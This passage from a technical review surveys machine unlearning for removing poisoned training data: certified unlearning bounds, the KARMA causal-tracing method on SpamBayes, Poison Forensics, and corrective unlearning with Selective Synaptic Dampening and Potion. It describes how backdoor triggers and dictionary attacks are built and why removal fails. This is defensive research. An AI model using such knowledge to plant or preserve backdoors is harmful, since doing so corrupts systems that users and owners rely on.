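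The forget set size $m$ must be much smaller than $n^{1/3}$ for the two-step result's definition and $n^{1/4}$ for the Gaussian one, where $n$ is the training set size. For 250 poisoned samples, that means far more than 16 million and 3.9 billion training samples, respectively. Like Kuang and Xia's general theorem, both results also assume independent samples from one population. Planted samples break this assumption, so $\varphi$ no longer has its stated meaning.

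### Removal without the original data

The methods described so far compute curvature from the retain set, which a model's owner may have deleted, or never had if the model came from another company. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the retain set with a surrogate dataset that resembles the original data. The method still requires access to the samples being forgotten.

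The gradient needs no surrogate, because the owner can calculate it from the forget set alone, as in the original Newton update. For the curvature, they take the surrogate's average Hessian $H_s$ and subtract the forget set's share:

$$\hat H_R = \frac{nH_s - mH_F}{n-m}$$

The owner then makes one Newton step and adds normally distributed noise. The error bound that sets the noise depends on the total variation distance TV between the original and surrogate distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When both datasets have $n$ samples, the bound is

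$$\Delta = \frac{2\gamma B m^2}{\alpha^3n^2} + \|\nabla L(w^*;F)\|_2\,\frac{2mn\beta\,\text{TV}}{(n\alpha-m\beta)^2}$$

The losses are averages, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest curvature, $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature changes, and $B$ limits the gradient of the loss. The left-hand term is the usual Newton error, and the right-hand term is proportional to the mismatch. Suppose an owner removes 250 of 100,000 samples, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = B = 1$, $\gamma = 0.25$ and a forget-set gradient of 0.5. A perfect surrogate gives a bound of about 0.003. A distance of 0.1 raises the bound to 0.029, so the owner needs about nine times as much noise.

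In tests on three image collections, Basaran and colleagues removed the influence of a tenth of the training data from a linear classifier that used ResNet-18 features. Its test accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of a retrained classifier's. But the proof requires the exact distance between the original and surrogate data, which the owner can't measure without the original data. The method estimates this distance by comparing the trained model with a second model trained on the surrogate, and if the estimate is too low, the method adds too little noise. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't cover ordinary deep networks.

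Poisoned data complicates the choice of surrogate. The formula subtracts the forget set's curvature from $H_s$ on the assumption that the surrogate represents the full training set, including the poison. If the surrogate is clean, $H_s$ doesn't contain the poison's curvature, so subtracting it introduces an error, though a small one when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues avoid curvature altogether. Their method works for any loss and any original training algorithm:

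1. Shrink the parameter vector to length $C_0$ if it is longer.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained samples and shrink it to length $C_1$ if it is longer.
3. Take a step of size $\eta$ and add normally distributed noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds, then fine-tune without noise to recover accuracy.

The proof compares this run with an imaginary one that starts from the retrained model. The two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart. Neither run uses the forget set, and the limit on the gradient controls how much farther apart one step can push them, whatever the shape of the loss. Each dose of noise hides part of the difference. In the simplest version, the required variance is

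$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\eta T\big)^2$$

More rounds spread the initial gap over more additions of noise, but each round also widens the gap. The best number of rounds is $C_0/(\eta C_1)$.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, they removed a random tenth of the data from a 4,000-parameter network for MNIST and a 20,000-parameter network for CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 run they plot, the noisy rounds cut accuracy to almost zero, but fine-tuning restored it quickly. The CIFAR-10 network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23, while retraining took 18 and 30 passes.

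They also added a new three-layer classifier to a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images, and certified removal from the new layers. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, removal took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining the same layers.

Larger networks do worse because every weight receives noise. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the gradient's maximum length stays fixed. At the same σ, the noise is about 220 times as long for a billion weights as for 20,000. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further fine-tuning steps. They reduced the damage by adding noise to one block of parameters at a time.

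Dolgova and Stich also explain why a worst-case certificate can't guarantee both good accuracy and a real saving over retraining. The proof holds for any two starting points, so one of them can be a network with random weights. If the repair produces a poor model with probability $q$ from the trained network, it does so from the random one with probability at most $e^\varepsilon q + 2\delta$. With ε = 1 and $q$ = 1%, that is about 2.7%. A repair that reliably produced a good model in few steps would therefore do the same from random weights, and retraining would be just as fast. By the same reasoning, the old model may have contributed little to the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured, since a random network put through the same noisy rounds should do nearly as well.

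A method can add less noise if it doesn't protect against every starting point. Dolgova and Stich set the noise by the likely distance between the original and retrained models, which is usually much smaller than $2C_0$. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* similarly sets the noise for the actual retain set instead of the worst possible one. Measuring the distance between the models would normally require retraining, so Dolgova and Stich estimate it, and their certificate holds only if the estimate is high enough. An estimate based on random deletions may be too low for poisoned data, because an attacker chooses samples to move the model.

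### How far the certificates reach

A certificate covers particular weights and a particular stage of training:

| Method | Weights covered | Training covered |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, film reviews | One linear layer on features from RoBERTa | That layer's training |
| Zhang and colleagues | All weights of networks up to ResNet-18 | The full run, but with ε of 100 or more |
| Basaran and colleagues | One linear layer on features from ResNet-18 | That layer's training, if the estimated distance is right |
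| Koloskova and colleagues, small networks | All 4,000 or 20,000 weights | The full run |
| Koloskova and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Three new layers | Those layers' training |
| Dolgova and Stich | All weights of ViT-Tiny | Training on CIFAR-10, if the estimated distance is right |

Koloskova and colleagues describe their whole ResNet-18 system as certified because the pretrained part is public and doesn't change. This is reasonable for a privacy request about the new data, but not for poison in the pretraining data. The same limitation applies to Guo and colleagues' linear layers.

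All the networks in the table are classifiers, and only the first involves a language model. Yang and Yeung write that exact and certified guarantees "do not transfer to full-parameter language models". They say this in one sentence of a literature review, citing papers from 2020 and 2021, and don't argue for it. The claim is correct for proofs that assume a convex loss, but too broad as a general rule. Replaying the training run, as in *Unlearning at Scale*, removes data from a language model exactly. The proof for noisy fine-tuning also applies unchanged to a language model, because it makes no assumption about the network, but it is difficult to keep the model accurate under that much noise.

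An owner could reduce the noise by certifying only a small adapter trained on top of a fixed language model, but retraining an adapter takes little compute, so the certificate would not save much.

Yang and Yeung tried to judge unlearning in language models by behaviour instead of proof. They tested 45 combinations of model and random seed, using models from five families with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When they set fixed limits on how much a repaired model could differ from the original in other respects, a properly retrained model passed in only one of the 45 cases. They then took models that still knew the facts to be forgotten and lowered the scores of the correct answers. In 12 cases, these models passed every test that used only their outputs, even with limits adjusted to the retrained model.

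## Causal unlearning: tracing mistakes back to training data

The removal methods described so far all start from a list of samples to delete. After an attack, the owner usually has no such list, only complaints about the model's mistakes. KARMA, the causal unlearning program that Cao and colleagues tested mainly on SpamBayes, uses these complaints to find the samples responsible.

KARMA takes a copy of the deployed model, its training set, and a small set of inputs whose correct labels an administrator has verified. It returns the groups of training samples that appear to cause the model's mistakes. The administrator inspects these groups, confirms which samples are poisoned, and has KARMA delete them from the model.

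### The oracle set

The inputs with verified labels form the oracle set, and most of them are reported mistakes. With a spam filter, users report legitimate emails that went to the spam folder and spam that reached the inbox. The administrator has to check each report, because an attacker could steer KARMA towards deleting good training data by reporting correctly classified emails as mistakes. For a malware detector, the checker could be a slower program that runs each file and examines its behaviour.

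KARMA judges every possible repair by the model's accuracy on the oracle set:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of misclassified samples in the oracle set}}{\text{size of the oracle set}}$$

Accuracy starts low because the set consists mostly of mistakes, and it rises as KARMA removes their causes. Cao and colleagues recommend adding some correctly classified inputs. Without them, accuracy starts at zero, so the first removal cannot lower it, however much it damages the rest of the model.

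Cao and colleagues tried training filters directly on five oracle sets, which have correct labels. Filters trained only on an oracle set were less than 60% accurate, because misclassified emails are a poor sample of ordinary email. Adding the oracle set to the poisoned training data gave an accuracy below 70%, because there were too few correct labels to outweigh the poison.

An earlier defence shows why the test set should contain the mistakes themselves. Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring the effect of each new email before training on it. They trained a filter on 20 emails, with and without the new one, and counted how many of 50 other emails each version classified correctly. They repeated this with five random selections. Each dictionary-attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most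 4.4. A simple threshold therefore caught every attack email in this preliminary test and flagged none of the 120 ordinary ones.

The same defence failed against a focused attack, which aims to block one particular email. For example, a dishonest contractor might send a company spam containing the names of rival bidders and their products, so that the filter later discards the rivals' bids. Those bids haven't arrived yet, so they aren't among the 50 test emails and the harm doesn't appear in the counts. KARMA runs after the damage, so the oracle set can include the blocked bid if someone has noticed it was missing.

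### From mistakes to suspects

KARMA can't try every possible group of training samples. A set of only 100 samples has about $10^{30}$ subsets. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that similar samples with the same label have similar effects on the model, so the neighbours of a poisoned sample are probably poisoned too. They measure similarity with a divergence score:

$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F(x)\cap F(y)|}$$

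Here $F(x)$ is the set of features of sample $x$, which for an email are mainly its words. A lower score means that two emails are more similar. Two emails with 40 words in common score 0.025, and two with 5 in common score 0.2.

The score ignores words that appear in only one of the two emails. This suits the dictionary attack because the attack emails in these tests were 1,000 to 2,000 words long. A misclassified 60-word email might share 50 words with a poisoned email and only 15 with a typical message from a colleague. Euclidean distance, the usual measure, would also count the thousand or more words found only in the poisoned email and place the two far apart. KARMA often failed to restore the filter's accuracy when Cao and colleagues ran it with Euclidean distance.

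The search for suspects has three steps:

1. KARMA separates the misclassified emails by their correct label, so that legitimate emails and spam form separate groups.
2. It divides each group into clusters. It picks a few emails at random as centres, assigns every other email to the centre with the lowest divergence score, and replaces each centre with the list of words that its cluster has in common. It repeats this until the clusters stop changing.
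3. For each centre, it finds the training sample with the lowest divergence score. This sample is a seed.

To avoid comparing each centre with hundreds of thousands of training emails, KARMA first arranges the training set in a tree. Each branch stores every word that appears in its emails, so no email on the branch can share more words with the centre than this list does. If the list scores worse than the best email found so far, KARMA can skip the whole branch without missing a better match.

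### How many samples to remove

From each seed, KARMA grows a group by repeatedly adding the training sample that has the most features in common with the whole group. To choose how much of the group to remove, it looks for the first peak in $g(s)$, the accuracy on the oracle set after removing the first $s$ samples. If the seed is poisoned, accuracy rises as KARMA removes the poisoned samples around it, levels off as they run out, and falls once KARMA starts removing useful clean samples. If accuracy is already lower after the first step, KARMA treats the group as clean.

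Each value of $g(s)$ requires a new model and a new test, so KARMA starts with large steps and reduces them as it approaches the peak. Suppose the first step size is 100 and the search produces these results:

| Samples removed | Accuracy on the oracle set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 200 | 84% |
| 300 | 86% |
| 400 | 83% |

Accuracy first falls at 400. The best size tested is 300, but the true peak may be on either side of it. KARMA therefore goes back two steps and searches between 200 and 400 with a step of 10, the square root of the old step.

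The search now tests 210, 220, 230 and so on. If the true peak is at 270, accuracy next falls at 280, which narrows the range to 260 to 280 and the step to 3. The step then shrinks to 2 and finally to 1. Not counting the measurement of the starting accuracy, the search gets within one sample of the peak after 18 measurements, whereas testing every size up to the peak would take about 270. KARMA also saves work within each measurement when two group sizes differ by only a few samples, because it retests only the oracle emails that contain words from those samples.

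KARMA stops at the first peak, even if removing more samples would lead to a higher one, because reaching the higher peak would require removing clean samples along the way. It can reach any remaining poison from another seed. When it runs out of seeds, it starts from randomly chosen samples until it has considered the whole training set, so an attacker can't evade the search just by making poisoned samples look unlike the mistakes they cause.

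Finally, KARMA goes through the suspected groups again, one at a time, and deletes a group only if this still raises accuracy on the oracle set, because an earlier deletion may already have corrected the same mistakes. With SpamBayes, KARMA deletes samples by subtracting them from the stored word counts, the exact method of Cao and Yang. KARMA then repeats the whole search on the repaired model until accuracy reaches the administrator's target or no group improves it.

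### In what sense the method is causal

KARMA intervenes on the training set and observes the effect. For a group of samples $G$, a training set $D$ and a training algorithm $A$, it measures

$$\text{effect}(G) = \text{accuracy}\big(A(D\setminus G)\big) - \text{accuracy}\big(A(D)\big)$$

A filter that screens training data for unusual samples relies on their appearance, so it can flag an odd but harmless email and miss an ordinary-looking one that does damage. Influence-based tracing, as in *Delta-Influence* (2024), estimates how much a sample contributed to a mistake without removing it. *CaMU* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "causal" in a different sense, applying causal inference to remove a known forget set from a deep network.

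An intervention can show that a group of samples causes mistakes, but not that an attacker planted them. If the training set lacks a certain kind of legitimate email, the filter may misclassify all email of that kind because of correctly labelled samples that happen to resemble it. Fixing this requires adding the missing kind of data, which KARMA can't do. The administrator has to recognise such cases when inspecting the results.

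The test can also overlook a real cause. If two groups of poison are each enough to produce a mistake, removing either one alone changes nothing. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, prove a version of this for organisations that train a model on their combined data. An auditor retrains the model without each organisation's data in turn and checks whether a known mistake disappears. The total loss is a weighted average

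$$L = \alpha L_c + (1-\alpha)L_p$$

where $L_c$ is the loss on clean data, $L_p$ is the loss on poisoned data and $\alpha$ is the clean share, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on both kinds of data at once. A backdoor makes this easy, because clean inputs don't contain the trigger, so the model can fit them and the poison together. The models with the lowest total loss are then exactly those with the lowest loss on both kinds, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If two organisations contributed the same poison, removing either one's data changes $\alpha$ but not the set of best models, so the backdoor remains and the auditor clears both attackers.

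A similar problem would arise with the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, where 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker had inserted 500, removing any group that contained fewer than half of them would leave more than 250, and the backdoor would still work.

Rose and colleagues point out that approximate unlearning can do better than exact retraining here. They analyse a method that trains the model to assign equal probability to every class on the suspected data. This uncertainty spreads to other inputs with the same trigger. By their formula, if eight organisations hold equal amounts of poisoned data and the model sorts images into ten classes, unlearning one organisation's data lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's label from 100% to about 89%. An auditor can measure that drop.

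In experiments with 20 data owners, this approach identified all the attackers behind a backdoor, even when there were eight. It did much worse against an attack that mislabels one small region of the data, identifying 40% of the attackers when there were two, 8% when there were four and none when there were eight.

This weakness affects KARMA less on a spam filter. KARMA gathers similar samples from the whole training set, so copies of the same poison are likely to end up in one group. Each poisoned email also adds to SpamBayes's word counts, so removing some of the poisoned emails usually reduces the damage even if others remain. The dictionary attacks in the tests contained up to 26 separate clusters of poisoned emails, and KARMA still repaired the filter.

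### Tests on 95 attacks

Cao and colleagues used 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron. Before the attacks, nine-tenths of them formed the training set. Another 25,870 were set aside to measure accuracy. For each attack, the researchers built an oracle set by running the poisoned filter on the remaining emails and keeping every email it misclassified, plus a tenth of those it classified correctly. The oracle sets contained roughly 5,000 to 15,000 emails.

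They ran 45 mislabelling attacks and 50 dictionary attacks, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 30%. The table gives results across all the attacks.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples found | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.97% |
| Clean samples kept | 85.5% | 90.8% | 94.3% |

For these accuracy tests, they deleted everything KARMA flagged without having an administrator inspect it first. Accuracy returned to within 0.9 percentage points of the clean filter's after mislabelling attacks and within 0.3 points after dictionary attacks. The poison KARMA missed was scattered through the training set and had little effect.

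KARMA also restored a spam filter based on a support vector machine to within one percentage point of its original 95.88% accuracy. On a copy of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, it found 98.9% of 15,520 poisoned programs and brought accuracy back to within 0.9 points of the original. Both systems are simple classifiers, and removing samples from them takes little computation.

Cao and colleagues then tested how KARMA performs with fewer reported mistakes. They chose one mislabelling attack at random and reduced the number of mistakes in its oracle set.

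| Share of the mistakes in the oracle set | Poisoned samples found |
|---|---|
| All | 98.2% |
| One half | 98.0% |
| One third | 96.9% |
| One tenth | 83.2% |

The share of clean samples kept did not change. The researchers repaired the filter using a tenth of the mistakes, collected a tenth of the mistakes that the repaired filter made, and ran KARMA again. After three such rounds, KARMA had found 98.2% of the poison, as much as with the full oracle set. An administrator can therefore start repairing the filter with the first reports and continue as more arrive.

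Without the correctly classified emails, KARMA still found 97.4–99.2% of the poison across all the attacks, but it kept only 79.3–85.7% of the clean samples, because it had less evidence of when a removal did harm.

Even the smallest of these oracle sets was probably more representative than real reports would be. Cao and colleagues knew the correct label of every held-out email, so they could draw on all of the filter's mistakes, whereas users report only the mistakes they notice. Nelson and colleagues observe that people read most of their inbox but rarely look in the spam folder, which is where a dictionary attack sends legitimate email. Users might therefore rarely report the mistakes that KARMA most needs.

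### How many flagged samples are poisoned

Cao and colleagues describe KARMA's precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) as high, but they give no figure for it. They report the share of clean samples that KARMA keeps, which can be high even when precision is low. If poisoned samples are rare, wrongly flagging even a small percentage of the clean samples can produce more false positives than there are poisoned samples.

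The paper's medians allow a rough estimate. Suppose 1% of 100,000 training samples are poisoned. KARMA finds 99.2% of the 1,000 poisoned samples, or 992. It keeps 90.8% of the 99,000 clean samples and flags the other 9,108. Precision is therefore

$$\frac{992}{992 + 9{,}108} \approx 9.8\%$$

so about nine in ten flagged samples are clean. This calculation does not come from the paper. It combines two medians taken across 95 different attacks, so the true figure for any one attack could be higher or lower. With the highest reported share of clean samples kept, 94.3%, precision would be about 15%, and with the lowest, 85.5%, about 6%.

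The same calculation gives very different results at other poisoning rates:

| Poisoned share of the training set | Share of the training set flagged | Share of flagged samples that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 4% | 12.8% | 31% |
| 15% | 22.7% | 66% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 82% |

Precision is reasonable for widespread mislabelling but poor for a dictionary attack, which needs only a small share of the data.

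Low precision increases the administrator's work. Cao and colleagues estimate that when 1% of the data is poisoned, an administrator has to inspect only 3% of it, with 2% for the oracle set and 1% for the poisoned samples that KARMA identifies. They call this a more than 30-fold reduction compared with checking the whole training set. But their estimate leaves out clean samples that KARMA flags by mistake. If KARMA flags 9.2% of the clean samples, the administrator has to inspect about 12% of the data, which is about an eightfold reduction. For a training set of 465,661 emails, KARMA would flag about 47,000, of which about 4,600 would be poisoned.

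Cao and colleagues also tested a version of the divergence score that gives less weight to features that are common in the group. The median share of clean samples kept rose to 92.3%, but the share of poison found fell to 92.3%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, precision would be about 11%, hardly better than before. For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, KARMA would have to keep about 99% of the clean ones.

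An administrator who only wants a working spam filter could delete everything KARMA flags without inspecting it. In the tests, this barely reduced accuracy, even though it usually removed about 9% of the clean emails. Cao and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to errors already in the Enron data. When they ran KARMA on the unpoisoned training set, accuracy rose by 0.1–0.2 percentage points. Deleting that much clean data could do more harm if the dataset were smaller, or if the deleted samples were the only examples of a rare but important kind.

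Inspection matters more when the administrator wants to identify the attacker. Cao and colleagues suggest blocking crowdworkers who deliberately mislabel data. In their simulation, each worker labelled about 466 emails. If false alarms were evenly distributed, KARMA would flag about 43 emails from an honest worker and about 462 from one who mislabelled everything, so the administrator could easily tell them apart by counting flagged emails. Counting would work less well against a worker who mislabelled only emails containing the word "laptop", because most of that worker's labels would be correct.

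### Applying the idea to neural networks

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, adapted this approach to neural networks that classify images or detect malware. Their method reverses KARMA's search for groups that cause mistakes. It starts with the entire training set and repeatedly discards groups that a mistake doesn't depend on, until only the poison remains.

Their method starts from a single misclassified input $x_a$ and the wrong label $y_a$ that the model gave it. It divides the training set into two clusters and unlearns one of them. If $F$ is the original model and $F^-$ the model after unlearning, it treats the cluster as innocent when

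$$\ell\big(F^-(x_a), y_a\big) \le \ell\big(F(x_a), y_a\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. A loss that doesn't rise means the model is still at least as confident in the attacker's label, so the attack doesn't depend on that cluster. The method discards the cluster and divides the rest again.

Shan and colleagues compare samples by how they affect the model's parameters, because a neural network has no word list for comparing them by shared features. They replace each sample's label with an equal probability for every class, compute the resulting gradient in the last layer, and cluster samples with similar gradients. To unlearn a cluster, they fine-tune the network to give every class equal probability on that cluster's samples while still classifying the others correctly. This unlearning is approximate and has no proven bound, but the search only requires checking whether the attack has become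 weaker.

The tracing method was tested on three kinds of attack with false labels and three with correct ones, using 1,000 misclassified inputs for each combination of attack and dataset. At least 98.4% of the training samples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples. Tracing a backdoor took about 11 minutes for a training set of 50,000 small images and almost two and a half hours for 1.28 million ImageNet images.

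They found slightly less of the poison, 97.1%, when the trigger was a physical object, such as glasses that people wore in the training photographs. Leaving the missed samples out of the attack reduced its success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of poisoned samples chosen at random. As with KARMA, the search tends to miss the samples that do the least harm.

These precision figures are much higher than those implied for KARMA, although the studies used different attacks and data. The three attacks with false labels poisoned 10% of the training set by default. At that rate, KARMA's medians imply a precision of about 55%, while Shan and colleagues measured about 99% or more. Testing groups by removal therefore doesn't have to be imprecise. But a 10% poisoning rate is much easier to work with than the tiny share of training text that can plant a backdoor in a language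 model.

### Why KARMA does not carry over to generative models

KARMA took a median of 6.21 times as long as training the filter, and between 3.81 and 34.1 times in individual attacks. Stopping at 90% accuracy reduced the maximum to 15.1 times. These times are acceptable for a spam filter, and they grow in proportion to the training set, far more slowly than if KARMA tested every subset. But they depend on SpamBayes being able to delete a sample by subtraction, which a language model can't do.

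The search would be impractical if the owner had to retrain the model for every measurement. In the worked example above, finding the right size for one group took 18 measurements, and a complete search tests many groups. For the 13-billion-parameter language model, 18 training runs would occupy 1,000 processors for about ten and a half days. For a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, they would occupy 20,000 processors for about seven years.

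With approximate unlearning, each measurement takes less compute but is less reliable. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) call repeated retraining "prohibitively expensive" and instead use gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting one of its training datasets. They then measure how much worse the model has become at predicting a test set, such as toxic text. A large change suggests that the training dataset taught the model to produce such text.

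Estimating each training dataset's influence by unlearning it requires a separate run for every dataset. To avoid that, Isonuma and Titov also try the reverse, unlearning the toxic text once and checking which training datasets the model then predicts less well. They tested both versions on a language model with 125 million parameters and eight pretraining datasets. Their estimates matched the results of retraining much better than estimates from existing methods did.

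Knowing which of eight datasets is responsible narrows the search, but a dataset can contain millions of documents, of which only 250 are poisoned. The reverse version could in principle score each document, but the model would have to process the whole training text once before unlearning and once after. Each pass takes a third of the computation of training, so scoring every document would take about two-thirds as much computation as exact retraining, and the owner would still have to remove the poison afterwards.

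KARMA's similarity measure is also hard to extend beyond email. It counts shared words, which works for emails because SpamBayes itself treats an email as a collection of words. But two long documents share hundreds of ordinary words whether or not they are poisoned, and a trigger phrase adds only a few more. Images have no words, and two photographs of the same object may have no pixel values in common at the same position. A generative model would need a different measure, such as the gradients that Shan and colleagues use, but computing a gradient for every training document takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

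The oracle set assumes that each input has a correct label. An email either is spam or isn't, but a question to a language model can have many acceptable answers. Some planted behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching to French, are still easy to score. Others, such as slightly biased advice or code with a subtle security flaw, require a judgement about what counts as a mistake, and that judgement affects which training samples the search finds. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) examines this by training language models on data with different kinds of corruption, including wrong answers and explanations that don't match the question. The best way to measure the model's behaviour depended on the kind of corruption, which the owner of an attacked model may not know.

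The owner of a backdoored model may also have no mistakes to report, because they may never see an input containing the trigger. Without such an input, the oracle set contains no example of the backdoor. The attacks on SpamBayes, by contrast, affected ordinary emails, so users would run into the errors.

Even when an owner has an example, the records needed to trace it may be missing. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) considers models that complete a programmer's code. Some earlier tracing methods use gradients saved during training, which developers of these models don't keep. Others look for poison in documents that the model retrieved while answering, but code-completion models have no retrieved documents.

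Tracing is more feasible in the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a method that compares internal representations identified almost all the backdoor samples among 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of which were poisoned. The method started from prompts that already contained the trigger.

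## When only some of the poisoned samples are known

A search for poisoned samples can miss some of them. KARMA overlooked up to 2% of the poisoned emails, and an owner who only spot-checks the training data will overlook far more. A better removal method can't make up for this, because even a model retrained without the known samples still learns from the missed ones.

A strong certificate can even guarantee that the backdoor usually survives, because it also limits how often a repaired model can fail to respond to the trigger. Suppose so much poison remains that 99% of retrained models respond to the trigger. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, at least 98.9% of repaired models then keep the backdoor. With a weaker certificate of ε = 3 and the same δ, the repair could remove the backdoor in up to 20% of cases.

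### Corrective unlearning

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues gave up retraining as the standard. Their goal is to correct the model's behaviour when the owner has identified only part of the bad data. They call everything the attacker altered the manipulated set, $S_m$. The owner knows only a forget set $F$ inside it, and the identified fraction is

$$\alpha = \frac{|F|}{|S_m|}$$

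The affected domain $\mathcal{D}_m$ contains the inputs on which the manipulation does harm, such as all images that show the trigger. Two measures describe a repair:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = P\big(\text{model}(x) = y \mid x \in \mathcal{D}_m\big)$$

$$\text{retained accuracy} = P\big(\text{model}(x) = y \mid x \notin \mathcal{D}_m\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label of $x$. Corrected accuracy is a stricter test than the attack success rate. If a repaired model classifies a triggered stop sign as a yield sign, the attack has failed but the model is still wrong.

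Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how gradient ascent can cause this error. A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. An ascent step on a poisoned sample lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the score of every other class in proportion to $p_k$. The most likely of the other classes gains the most, so the trigger may make the classifier predict that class instead.

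Goel and colleagues assume that $F$ is a random sample of the manipulated set, as it would be if the owner carefully inspected a random part of the training data. To find a tenth of the poison this way, the owner would have to inspect a tenth of the data, or 26 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

The owner must then infer something about the unknown poison from the known samples. Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory which suggest that training a detector on these samples may be impossible when they are few, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to detect. In their trigger tests, the owner knows at most 500 poisoned images, each made up of 3,072 numbers.

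### Retraining fails on triggers

Goel and colleagues tested two manipulations, a backdoor and interclass confusion, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. For the backdoor, they took 500 images, turned 0.3% of each image's pixels white in the bottom right corner, and relabelled the images as class zero. For interclass confusion, they swapped the labels of half the images in two classes (cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, maples and oaks in CIFAR-100). They then varied α from 10% to 100% and compared exact retraining with four approximate methods.

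When the owner had identified all the manipulated images, retraining gave the best corrected accuracy. Against the trigger, retraining did not help until the owner had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images, but against swapped labels it improved steadily as the identified fraction α rose.

The difference comes from the images left behind. At the start, half of the cat photos have the label "dog". Once the owner has removed 80% of these, five correctly labelled cats remain for every wrong one, and the network can learn from the majority. The trigger has no correctly labelled majority, because every remaining image that shows it has the attacker's label. Finding 80% of 500 poisoned images leaves 100, which is enough for a complete attack, since Goel and colleagues saw similar results when they poisoned only 100 images to begin with.

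Fine-tuning on the retain set failed for the same reason. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Foster and colleagues had designed for privacy requests, was the only method that corrected the trigger with just 10% of the poison identified. But it did not help with swapped labels, and in the trigger tests it lowered retained accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. The other methods left retained accuracy on the trigger task unchanged or slightly higher.

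The researchers repeated the trigger test on PCam, a set of lymph node scans that the model classifies as cancerous or not. Dampening again worked at small α, and so did Scrub, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set. Scrub had struggled with ten classes, but with only two, moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one.

### How dampening works

Selective Synaptic Dampening edits the parameters directly and does no further training, so the undiscovered poison has no chance to teach the model the trigger again. It takes four steps:

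1. For each parameter $i$, compute its importance $I_{D,i}$ on the whole training set. This is roughly the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that parameter.
2. Compute the same quantity, $I_{F,i}$, on the forget set.
3. Select the parameter if $I_{F,i} > \tau\, I_{D,i}$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that the owner chooses.
4. Multiply each selected parameter by

$$\beta_i = \min\left(\frac{s\,I_{D,i}}{I_{F,i}},\; 1\right)$$

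The constant $s$ sets the strength of the dampening. If $\tau = 10$ and $s = 1$, a weight of 0.8 that is 50 times as important to the forget set as to the training set shrinks to 0.016. A weight that is three times as important does not change.

The undiscovered poison is still in the training set, but it barely affects the comparison. Suppose a parameter has importance 1 on every triggered image and 0 on all others. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, its average importance is 0.01 on the training set and 1 on the forget set, so the ratio is 100 whether the owner has found 50 of the poisoned images or all 500.

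This works only if a few parameters account for most of the effect. Goel and colleagues found a handful of outlier ratios for the trigger, as high as 800, but no ratio reached 200 for swapped labels. They infer that confusion between two classes is spread over many parameters, which the network also needs to tell other things apart.

### What Potion changed

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) traced the loss of accuracy to two faults. The importance estimates are noisy, and a parameter whose estimated importance on the training set is near zero can get a huge ratio by accident. Dampening then shrinks a parameter the model needs.

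Their remedy builds on a variant of dampening that measures importance by how strongly a parameter affects the squared length of the model's output vector. They drop the square:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\|f(x_k;\theta)\|_2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

The derivative of a squared length is twice the length times the length's derivative, so squaring gives extra weight to inputs with large outputs. Extreme ratios are rarer without squaring.

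The other fault was in the choice of threshold. Goel and colleagues had picked settings by weighing the change in the model's answers on the forget set against its accuracy on validation data. That accuracy is misleading if the owner has only the contaminated training set to measure it on. When the repair works, the model starts to classify the undiscovered poisoned images correctly, but these answers count as errors because the images have false labels.

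Potion therefore uses only the forget set. It starts with a very small edit and enlarges it in steps of 10%. After each step, it measures how often the model still gives the attacker's label, and it stops when this rate has fallen to a fifth of its original value. The target rate isn't 0% because some triggered images really belong to class zero, the attacker's label, and the model would have to misclassify them to reach 0%.

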